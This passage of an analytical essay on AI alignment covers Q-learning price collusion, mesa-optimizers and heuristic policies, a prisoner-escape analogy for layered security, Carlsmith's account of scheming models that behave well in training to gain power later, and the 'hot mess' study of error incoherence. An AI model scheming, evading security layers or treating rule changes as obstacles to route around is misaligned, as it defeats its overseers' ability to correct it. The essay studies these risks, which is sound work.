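There is no obvious reason for a rule that deters price cuts to respond the same way to a price rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have a simpler explanation. In 89% of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually lead back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the firms return there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the algorithms were good at restarting cooperation.

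The punishment also fails to deter the most profitable ways of undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to each algorithm after training and found that it would raise profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the figure was 10.4%. On this account, prices stay high because neither algorithm tries the more profitable strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Calvano and colleagues themselves later called such collusion "spurious", as opposed to "genuine" collusion, which depends on reward and punishment; customers pay the same high prices in either case.

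How often this would happen in real markets is less clear. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which algorithms that experimented enough did not collude. Learning is also slow, taking 850,000 periods with typical settings, or about eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation first, but what an algorithm learns with one partner is of little use with another. However, *Learning to Charge More* proves that high prices can persist with any number of firms under certain conditions, and gives a lower bound on the probability that they emerge.

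Calvano and colleagues trained these algorithms for profit, and the high prices were profitable. The experiment therefore shows that harm can arise without a represented plan to collude, but not that it can arise without any objective. After training, each algorithm needs only a list of 225 prices, one for each situation, and nothing in that list represents an agreement or the rival's intentions. The objective was in the training process, which kept the pricing choices that had earned more.

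The experiment with new partners also supports the argument that heuristic policies lose competence after a distribution shift. A new partner creates combinations of prices that were rare in the algorithm's training, and the algorithm responds to them almost arbitrarily. This loss of competence benefited customers, because prices fell most of the way to the competitive level.

### Whether the harm adapts

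Heuristic policies may still be safer than planners if the harm they do doesn't adapt when people try to stop it. A planner that finds one route blocked can look for another. The four mechanisms that produced the harm in these animals and markets differ in whether the harm adapts.

A cue can mislead every individual in the same way, as polarized light misleads mayflies. This harm doesn't adapt, so removing the cue can prevent most of it. When researchers replaced a shiny surface with one that barely polarized light, the landings almost stopped. But people have to identify the right cue. *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* found that matt paint doesn't solve the problem of black cars attracting insects that look for water.

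Harm can also persist when feedback keeps returning the system to the same trigger. In an ant mill, each lap strengthens the trail that the ants follow on the next. Knight's server never registered that an order was complete, so it kept sending more. Such feedback can look like resistance to intervention. If a regulator forced one of the simulated firms to cut its price for a single period, the high prices would usually return about five periods later. However, the algorithms would not get better at restoring high prices with practice as long as their tables stayed fixed. A lasting change that breaks the loop, such as a new rival, would bring prices down.

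Many copies acting alike can turn a small error into a large one, even if they don't learn side by side. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites a result by Cao and Hu that firms using the same AI model can end up with high prices because the model makes their prices move together. Fixed copies also don't adapt to a correction, and one good correction can work for all of them, but a bad one spreads just as easily, as Knight's staff found when they changed seven servers at once.

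The exception is selection by an outside process, which can make harm adapt even if no individual policy does. When Calvano and colleagues paired their algorithms with new partners and let them keep learning, $\Delta$ fell from 85% to about 20% but quickly rose again. The algorithms settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, although at a somewhat lower profit. A firm could get a similar effect by trying several programs that never learn and keeping the most profitable. If a regulator blocked one way of keeping prices high, the same selection could favour another, even if no program represented the regulator or the rule.

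Selection can reduce or worsen the harm from fixed rules, depending on what it favours. Natural selection acts against mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt, though perhaps too slowly to save the population, while training for profit reinforces an algorithm that overcharges customers. A fixed set of rules may be unable to get around a safeguard, but if developers keep retraining it for a reward that the safeguard reduces, the retraining could produce rules that do.

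## Policies that combine fixed rules with planning

A fixed rule can't search for a way around a safeguard, but it can start a planner that does. People often act this way, as when a commuter takes the car out of habit and then plans carefully around a road closure. The case for heuristic policies is based on comparing pure collections of rules with pure planners, but many capable systems may combine the two.

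### Rules that call a planner

Barnett's lander was an example of a more general design, the switch-case agent, named after a programming construct that selects one of several blocks of code. The agent repeatedly classifies its current situation and carries out the sequence of actions assigned to that class. If it misclassifies a situation, it competently carries out the wrong sequence of actions.

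Barnett argued that agents that work this way need not be simple, because a sequence of actions can be arbitrarily complicated. One class might call a subroutine that proves a theorem, and another might call one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines would search internally, so the agent could be as competent as a planner. But the outer rules would still choose between subroutines without comparing outcomes, and the error would be that they call the wrong one.

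Barnett warned against assuming that such an agent is mistaken about its situation and will correct itself as it learns more. The lander already detects red ground well, and a better camera would only help it find the crater.

One reader objected that computing a route to Paris obviously involves search, and imagined an agent with three rules. It cries and flails when in pain, approaches an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action that will bring it the most grandchildren. The first two rules hardly make this agent different from a pure optimizer. Barnett answered that the failure did not come from the search. That reply is fair, but it means the example shows only that a competent failure can originate outside any search, while the competence may still come from one.

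### Is a list of cases an objective?

Hubinger replied that Barnett had described ordinary optimization, with a switch statement determining the objective. Suppose that $c(s)$ is the class to which the agent assigns situation $s$, and that each class $k$ has its own reward function $R_k$. If every subroutine searches, the agent's policy is

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a R_{c(s)}(s,a).$$

Hubinger treats $c$ as part of a piecewise objective, one that differs between classes of situation. Barnett treats $c$ as a rule that comes before any objective. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

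Barnett gave the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Barnett thought it more natural to say that this person is following a conditional instruction, though an observer could also say that the person is maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails. Hubinger saw nothing unnatural in piecewise objectives and no reason to expect objectives to be smooth.

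Barnett replied that an objective full of special cases explains nothing, since one could just as well say that a calculator maximizes the probability of producing whatever its source code makes it produce.

The description-length test supports Hubinger's account for an agent with a few goals and a simple rule for choosing between them, and Barnett's complaint for an agent with thousands of unrelated classes.

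The exchange did not refute Hubinger's other claim, that dangerous capability probably needs optimization. Barnett's most capable agents get their competence from subroutines that search. The reader who mentioned the grandchildren agreed that a large enough look-up table could in principle work without search, but asked why humans had evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics worked just as well. Barnett had no example of a highly capable agent that never searches.

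### What an inspection of the network would find

The two views differ in what they imply for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A reply to Barnett in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* suggests that if all the dangerous models search internally, researchers may be able to separate them into parts, find the part that holds the objective, and check it. Hubinger did not expect a switch statement to make this much harder, because fixed cases are easy to read and most of the difficulty comes from the optimization.

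Barnett thought that this kind of inspection could fail. An inspector who found the route planner's objective, short travel time, would see nothing wrong with it, because the fault would be in the rule that sent the agent to Paris. Barnett was especially worried about conditions nested inside one another within a larger loop. The original definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicit objective. Barnett took this to mean one that is easy to extract, and predicted that extracting a consistent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

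Hubinger was more concerned about objectives that change in a feedback loop with the optimization itself, as human objectives seem to. A hypothetical example from a later debate shows how this might happen. A web-browsing system reads, on a site it relies on, that conspiracy theories are dangerous. It starts leaving any page about them and blacklisting sites that link to those pages. As it gets better at planning, it plans ahead to avoid the subject, so it never comes across anything that would weaken its original rule of leaving those pages.

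In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the work on goal misgeneralization, distinguished three levels of worry, from most general to most specific. The first is that a trained system generalizes badly in any way at all. The second is that it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal, but the wrong one. The third is that the system contains an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and a utility function that scores outcomes. Shah thought readers of the work on mesa-optimizers tended to worry about the third level, and he wanted them to test their proposed solutions against the second.

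Mikulik, who had helped develop the idea of mesa-optimizers, largely agreed. Mikulik thought that talk of optimization assumed too much, but that talk of goals did not. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* also argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer would not require explicit search. When Mikulik asked how to classify a bag of heuristics that systematically leads to bad outcomes, Hubinger probably wouldn't have called it a mesa-optimizer unless the heuristics guided a planning process. Humans probably did count as mesa-optimizers, but not as a central example.

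### Three prisoners

The reader who told Barnett that people search explicitly when trying to get out of debt developed the point with a story about three prisoners. Alice is obsessed with getting out, and eats, sleeps and socializes only as much as helps her escape. Carol reads, works and chats, and would walk out through an open door but never looks for one. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour watching the guards, exploring the grounds and thinking hard about how to break out.

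As a personality, Bob resembles Carol. To the prison's architect, he resembles Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five are open to Carol is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

so the prison holds her with a probability of 99.999%. Alice or Bob will instead arrange for all five layers to fail at once. Alice will find a plan sooner, but the reader considered this a difference of degree. What matters, on this view, is whether explicit optimization for a bad goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour.

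The difference in how much time Alice and Bob spend planning can still matter to the prison's architect. If a good plan takes 1,000 hours of work, Alice, at 16 hours a day, needs about two months, and Bob needs almost three years. A prison that changed its locks and routines every six months might hold Bob but not Alice. But an AI system that runs quickly or in many copies could do a great deal of planning even if it spent only a small share of its time on it.

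The example doesn't carry over directly to rules that never plan. Carol is the closest to a heuristic policy and is also the safe one. But the 99.999% figure depends partly on the assumption that she tries the doors only once. If she tried them every night, with a fresh chance each time, her chance of getting out within ten years would be about 3.6%. In a prison with 1,000 Carols, about 36 would escape in that time, on average.

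The other assumption is that the layers fail independently. Suppose a power cut opens every door on one night in 1,000. Carol's chance of getting out on any given night is then about 100 times higher, and she would almost certainly get out over ten years of nightly attempts. Repetition and shared causes of failure can therefore partly substitute for planning, but the remedies differ. A sixth independent layer would cut Carol's nightly chance by another factor of ten, while Bob would study it and change his plan.

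Another reader doubted that people could be highly dangerous without explicit optimization, and mentioned the September 11 attackers, who must have planned. Barnett admitted to not having argued the point adequately. A better example of danger without explicit optimization is the guided missile in *Selection vs Control*. The essay distinguishes optimization that selects among options from optimization that steers as it goes, and criticizes the original account of mesa-optimizers for leaving out the second kind. A missile probably steers by formulas, without searching through options. But engineers chose the formulas and armed the missile, and somebody launched it, so the example shows that a system can do great harm without planning if people have already done the planning and given it the means.

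### Clean and messy goals

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a system can be goal-directed. In clean goal-directedness, the system has a goal slot and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, using a model of the world and general reasoning about means and ends. Training could change the goal without changing the engine. In messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations activate, so the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs and skills.

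Carlsmith connects messiness with being "sphex-ish", a term named after a digger wasp known for mechanically repeating a routine. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal but stops promoting it when its inputs change slightly. Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle of a spectrum of sphex-ishness. People can reason through a task they have never done before, but they also find themselves taking a cookie because they walked past the jar.

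Training on a wide range of tasks favours explicit reasoning, which adapts to new obstacles, while pressure to perform quickly on a narrow range favours heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith therefore expects AI systems at roughly human level, and even somewhat above it, to remain partly sphex-ish. That doesn't guarantee safety, because humans are also partly sphex-ish and still seek power.

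Messiness does make scheming harder. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Its good behaviour can't consist entirely of fixed habits, because it has to be ready to drop them when the plan requires. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, one who loves the work and an animal-rights advocate who took the job to earn money for animal charities. The advocate would probably do the job worse, despite trying hard, because compassion affects how a person handles animals. Similarly, a messy model that only pretended to share its developers' aims might perform worse than one that really shared them.

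The distinction also affects whether capability and alignment can vary independently. In a clean design, a distribution shift could corrupt the goal but leave the engine intact, which is the malign case. In a messy system, the same heuristics contribute to both the goal and the skills, so a shift that distorts the goal may also damage some of the skills. The extent of that damage is an empirical question, though the game agents kept their skills, apparently without a separate engine.

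OpenAI's o-series models work through a problem before they answer. After their release, Shah argued that reasoning at length does not prove that a model has a clean design, with an explicit goal that someone could replace with another.

### Do capable agents tend towards one fixed goal?

A mixture might also be only a stage on the way to something cleaner. Alignment researchers use "strong coherence" for a system whose choices approximate

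$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(s) \mid a\right],$$

where $U$ is a single, unchanging utility function over states of the world $s$. A related term, "wrapper mind", describes a system in which one fixed goal governs all the rest of the machinery.

Critics of strong coherence point out that no known animal, including humans, is strongly coherent. Fear, play, friendship and love helped mammals reproduce, but mammals value them for their own sake. The critics infer that training, like evolution, produces values that influence decisions in particular contexts and change with experience. A system with such values would have no obvious reason to replace them with a single goal. One critic asked an opponent whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximizer of a simple utility function.

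Opponents reply that a sufficiently capable system might notice that the influences on its behavior conflict, and resolve the conflicts. Humans can't edit their own brains, so their example doesn't show what a system that could edit itself would do. Even a system that didn't change itself could build a more coherent successor. Designers could also put any capable mind inside a loop that generates plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best. They add that coherence doesn't have to be perfect to matter. Full coherence is computationally out of reach, but a system could be far more coherent than a person.

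The first answer assumes much of what it needs to prove, as the critics complained, because a system would make its values more consistent only if it already cared about the results. The point about successors is harder to dismiss, since people have messy values and are building AI systems of new designs. If that point is right, a mixture may stay relatively safe only until someone uses it to build a system of a different design.

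The central example in the debate about wrapper minds was an imaginary agent that has trained on thousands of games and can win games it has never seen. It studies each new game, forms a goal suited to that game and pursues it. One side argued that the agent must have some general representation of winning to keep forming suitable goals in unfamiliar games, and that this amounts to having one goal. The other side thought that the part that forms the goals could itself be a collection of learned associations, such as trying to shoot players in the other colour when everyone carries a gun and wears red or blue.

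Both designs would win the familiar kinds of game. In a game that looked like a shooter but rewarded players for standing still for 30 seconds, both would have to discover this by trial and error. But they would respond differently to learning about a shortcut. For example, if an animal's only goal were to spread its genes, discovering that it could clone itself would matter more to it than anything else it had learned, whereas an animal that cared about food, rest and offspring would carry on as before.

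Success in training can't settle the wrapper-mind dispute, because the dispute is about behaviour that training never tests. One critic called strong coherence "plausibly" unnatural but labelled the whole case low-confidence speculation, and asked for experiments on whether systems become more coherent as they grow or train for longer. The dispute matters to the argument about heuristic policies because a wrong goal in a wrapper mind affects everything the system does, whereas a wrong contextual value affects behaviour only where something activates it.

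### A correct planner with a faulty trigger

A hospital robot that carries parcels might have an outer rule that sends parcels with a red stripe to the incinerator and all others to the medicine store. A planner then finds the quickest route, using another lift if one is out of order. In training, only clinical waste had a red stripe. Then a new supplier starts delivering medicines in red-striped boxes.

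For the robot to burn the medicines, its stripe detector, its route planner and its wheels all have to keep working. The results differ according to what fails:

| What goes wrong in the new conditions | What happens to the new medicines |
|---|---|
| Only the link between red stripes and waste | The robot takes them efficiently to the incinerator |
| The link, and the stripe detector misses the stripe | They reach the medicine store by luck, but so would real waste |
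| The link, and the planner can't find a route | They sit in a corridor until somebody notices |

A better planner can therefore make things worse. Let $f$ be the share of parcels that are medicines with a red stripe, and $m$ the probability that the robot completes a journey. A burnt parcel costs $h$, a stranded one costs $k$, and a correct delivery costs nothing. The expected cost per parcel is

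$$C = f\,m\,h + (1-m)\,k.$$

Raising $m$ increases the harm whenever $fh > k$. If 5% of parcels are affected, a more reliable planner does net harm when burning a parcel is more than 20 times as bad as stranding one. This is the same condition as the earlier one for wrong goals, $q\,H_w > H_i$, although here the planner isn't faulty.

The mixture also plans around obstacles once its rule has triggered, but it doesn't resist changes to the rule itself. If a porter blocks the corridor to the incinerator, the planner finds another route, just as it would for a correct delivery. If an engineer changes the rule about stripes, the burning stops.

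That depends on how much of the world the planner models. This one models corridors and lifts. A planner that could also send messages might ask one of the porter's colleagues to clear the corridor. A planner that modelled the engineer might treat a rule change halfway through a delivery as another obstacle to completing it.

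## Measuring whether language models' errors are random or systematic

The hospital robot would burn every red-striped parcel, so anyone who watched it for a while could tell that its errors were systematic. A language model's errors are harder to classify, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein suggested that people should expect this kind of inconsistency from intelligent systems.

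### The hot mess hypothesis

Many fears about advanced AI assume that a very intelligent system would also be "supercoherent", pursuing one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this, because humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet yet change their goals and sabotage themselves. The hot mess hypothesis is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

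To test it, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, animals and plants, famous people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence (one person took two roles). Sohl-Dickstein asked the coherence group to consider, among other things, how well a single fixed utility function could explain what each entity does. Nobody ranked the entities on both scales, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants the hypothesis.

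Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the people who judged coherence disagreed widely, so they may have interpreted the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and acknowledged that a clever animal's plans might look incoherent just because people don't understand them.

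Critics suggested other explanations. A thermostat may seem coherent because a simple model predicts its behavior, even though it would be useless outside the narrow conditions it was built for. The list of organizations contains only well-known ones. If an organization can become well known by being either clever or well coordinated, the two qualities could be negatively correlated on the list even if they are unrelated in general.

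A more important reply was that a system that is good at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is coherent. People may be incoherent, but they build roads and helicopters and influence their surroundings far more than any other animal does. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this, describing a system's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. A system with ten times the capability of another and half the coherence would still be five times as effective. Developers also have a reason to select for effective capability, since customers have little use for a capable model that keeps undermining its own work.

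### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace people's impressions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually apply these terms to a model they retrain several times, but here the model stays fixed and only the attempts differ.

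For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list of numbers with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for each of the others. Let $f$ be a similar list for one attempt by the model, and $\bar f$ the average of these lists over all attempts. One version of the split, based on a measure called the Brier score, is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y - f\rVert^2 = \lVert y - \bar f\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \bar f - f\rVert^2.$$

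Error-incoherence is then the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions $q_i$:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}.$$

Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model answers it 30 times. These are the results for five possible models:

| Answers in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
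|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C and D 10 times each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A 15 times, B 15 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A 15 times, and B, C and D 5 times each | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the third row, the average answer is half A and half B. It differs from the correct answer by 0.5 on each of those options, so the squared bias is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Half the attempts are wrong, each with an error of 2, so the average error is 1. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.5.

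The second model is never right and chooses among the wrong answers at random, yet two thirds of its error counts as bias. The last model is nearly always right and makes the same mistake whenever it fails, but its error-incoherence is 0.9. In general, if a model gives one particular wrong answer in a fraction $e$ of its attempts and is otherwise correct, its error is $2e$ and its squared bias is $2e^2$, so its error-incoherence is

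$$1 - e.$$

If a model improved from 50% wrong to 1% wrong, its score on this measure would rise from 0.5 to 0.99, even if it made the same mistake every time it was wrong. Incoherent failures are supposed to further no single outcome, and the score doesn't show whether that is true of the model's failures.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM made a related objection. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so a nearly flawless model can score very high. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high score should reassure anyone that it would not coherently act against people's interests. On the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

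A commenter who defended the study replied that rocks are irrelevant because the study is about capable systems. That answers only the second half of the objection. Another commenter pointed out that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where opponents can exploit any predictable player. The multiple-choice and coding tasks don't reward randomness in this way, but in a negotiation or a military exercise, a high randomness score might reflect skill.

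### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose parameters are public. All of these models can reason at length before answering. The tasks included answering difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, answering general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, and fixing real software problems from SWE-bench. The models also answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would feel about changes to their objectives.

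They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and made three attempts with each set. They also let the commercial models express uncertainty by giving a probability for each option instead of guessing one. For SWE-bench, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. The main multiple-choice results use a version of the measure based on logarithms of probabilities, but the Brier version gave similar results.

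The most consistent finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers grouped questions by the average length of the model's reasoning and calculated error-incoherence for each group. It rose with length for every model, though at different rates. Open-ended safety questions had no agreed right answer to measure bias against, but the content of the answers also generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

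An alternative explanation is that models reason for longer about harder questions. Accuracy was lower on those questions, and a model that doesn't know an answer may guess. One commenter thought the finding was trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes but shouldn't make a model more misaligned.

The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than that question's median and those with less. Error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning, although accuracy was similar in both. They found the same on SWE-bench when they divided attempts by the number of actions. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain these gaps in error-incoherence.

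A second critic argued that even this comparison does not establish the conclusion. On many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one could justify any answer. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the structure of the question, which would reveal little about the models. A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it has already become confused.

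The study's researchers also used the models' settings to allow more reasoning. Accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is closer to a test of what longer reasoning does, because the researchers changed the allowance themselves. It suggests that reasoning for longer doesn't in itself make a model's errors less consistent. Unusually long reasoning is better understood as a warning sign, which could still help someone decide whether to trust an answer.

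Averaging multiple answers reduced error-incoherence much more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. With groups of size $E$, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and the bias stayed the same, as expected from theory. For the third model in the table, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.5 to about 0.016 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03.

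### Do larger models make less consistent errors?

The hot mess hypothesis predicts that more capable models will be less coherent, and the evidence is mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions.

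The improvement on easy questions is the opposite of what we would expect from the formula $1-e$. One possible reason is that larger models stop making occasional slips, so most of their remaining errors are on questions they always get wrong. The answer key might be wrong for some of these questions, though the researchers assume it is always correct.

RobertM accused the researchers of emphasizing the results that suited them. Their abstract mentions several settings in which larger models were more incoherent, but RobertM noted that in most experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. With Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. RobertM thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise.

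The commenter who defended the study objected that size and coherence had no clear relationship in some of the results, and RobertM softened part of the criticism. The commenter added that the study's authors had described the relationship as inconsistent, and their blog post does use that word for the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. That leaves little support for the hypothesis that smarter models are messier, but it does support the weaker claim that making models larger doesn't reliably make their errors more consistent. The length of a model's reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than its size did.

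Another commenter asked how anyone could think agents were becoming less coherent when companies were training them to stay coherent over longer and longer tasks. Both trends can occur together because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, while staying coherent over a long task depends on the amount of random error. Suppose a model's squared bias falls from 0.25 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.25 to 0.04. Its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though it makes far fewer random errors.

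### Small networks that imitate an optimizer

In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained their own networks to behave like an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest value of a function. They used

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b),$$

which describes a bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at $b$. The matrix $A$ makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. A hand-written program took small downhill steps of fixed length from 20,000 random starting points, and the networks learned to predict each step as a string of digits. The smallest network had about 47,000 parameters and the largest about 5 million.

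In the test, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, and each step began from the network's own prediction for the previous one. This is behaviour cloning, in which mistakes can compound, and it is probably the part of the study closest to a distribution shift.

Errors became more incoherent as the networks took more steps. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer, and their bias fell much faster with size than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

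RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from inability. They lost the path and got stuck, which is a consistent error but not one caused by pursuing a wrong goal. If bias can come from either incompetence or a wrong goal, a fall in bias doesn't show which one has gone away.

The study's defender thought this missed the main result. A common worry is that an AI system will develop a powerful general ability to achieve goals before training has fixed which goals it should pursue. Such a system would be good at achieving whatever goal it had, so its failures would usually be consistent, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. If variance remains after most of the bias has gone, that is some evidence against this worry. But the defender also called the study as a whole extremely weak evidence about whether more capable AI will be confused rather than scheming.

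Even that may be too generous a reading of this experiment. The training data contained one objective and no proxy cue that could have led the networks to a different one. Each network also chose the most probable next digit at every step, so it would always take the same path from a given starting point. The variance therefore came from differences between starting points, whereas in the other experiments it came from repeated attempts at the same task.

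Hägele and colleagues also offered a general reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning each output helps determine the next. They argue that very few of all possible dynamical systems optimize one fixed quantity, so developers should not expect to get one that does without considerable effort. RobertM responded with text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare. Training is a directed search, and companies are making a considerable effort to build systems that can solve hard problems over long periods.

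### What the authors conceded

One of the study's authors replied to RobertM and agreed with some of the criticism. The author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. The study had not examined how many errors a model makes overall, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing, especially in the blog post, had overstated what the results meant for AI alignment, and for superintelligence in particular.

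The revised versions of both texts now use the term "error-incoherence". They keep the main conclusion, that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. In the blog post's hypothetical example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

An AI that read poetry on one day in a thousand would have high error-incoherence even if it followed a fixed rule, such as reading poetry whenever it opened a message in French. An engineer could find that rule, and an attacker could exploit it. The errors within a single bad day might also be closely related, each making the next more likely.

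### Rules and goals can each produce both kinds of error

The measure doesn't show whether a model has a goal, and the study didn't group models by whether they had one. A rule-based policy can fail with no variance, like Knight Capital's server, which responded to orders in the same faulty way each time. A planner with a fixed goal can have high variance if it explores different routes, or if chance events early in a task lead it to different plans.

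Some of the measured variance may also come from models responding predictably to irrelevant details. The GPQA and MMLU prompts contained ten different sets of example questions. If a model tended to choose B whenever the last example's answer was B, it would be following a rule, but its answers to the same question would differ between prompts and look incoherent.

Most of the tasks don't test distribution shift either. The models answered standard benchmark questions and fixed ordinary software problems, which Hägele and colleagues chose because bias is defined only where there is a known right answer. The study therefore bears only indirectly on whether a policy loses its competence in unfamiliar conditions. It shows that a capable model can fail inconsistently under ordinary conditions, even when the cues it learned to rely on are still present.

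The researchers divide bias into two parts. The first is the difference between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded. The second is the difference between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks, because passing the tests and choosing the right answer were what the developers wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the second part to dominate as models improve, because greater capability reduces the variance and the first part of the bias but not the second. So they recommend more work on faulty training objectives.

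RobertM raised a case in which the measure would fail completely. A schemer that behaved well while researchers tested it would make only ordinary mistakes in those tests, so its errors could look random and harmless. The defender replied that the results should still make a misaligned superintelligence seem somewhat less likely, if they are evidence that models learn the right targets before they can reliably reach them. Both points can be true, but the defender's depends heavily on the experiment with small networks.

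### Newer models and longer tasks

Since Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, models have become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures this ability with a time horizon. It has AI agents attempt software tasks, estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, and fits a curve relating that time to an agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. This length reflects a task's difficulty and not the agent's working time, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

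METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, added in August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The original measurements had shown task length doubling every four months.

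If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes would mean a risk of about 26% per hour, and a horizon of 16 hours about 4%. Under that assumption, random mistakes become much rarer as horizons grow, even if they make up a larger share of all mistakes.

The assumption of a constant hourly risk of failure may be wrong, however. METR also reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the hourly risk were constant, GPT-5's chance of success would have been between about 40% and 63% on every task. METR normally runs each task six times, so fewer than one task in ten would have produced all successes or all failures, but about two thirds did.

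These figures also give a rough error-incoherence for whole tasks. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A task that the model always fails then has an error of 1 and no variance, while a task that it fails with probability $q$ has an error of $q$ and a variance of $q(1-q)$. If the three groups are the same size and $q$ is the failure rate in the mixed group, the result is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{1+q},$$

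which is never more than about 0.17. By this measure, most of GPT-5's error was systematic, even on tasks that would take a person hours.

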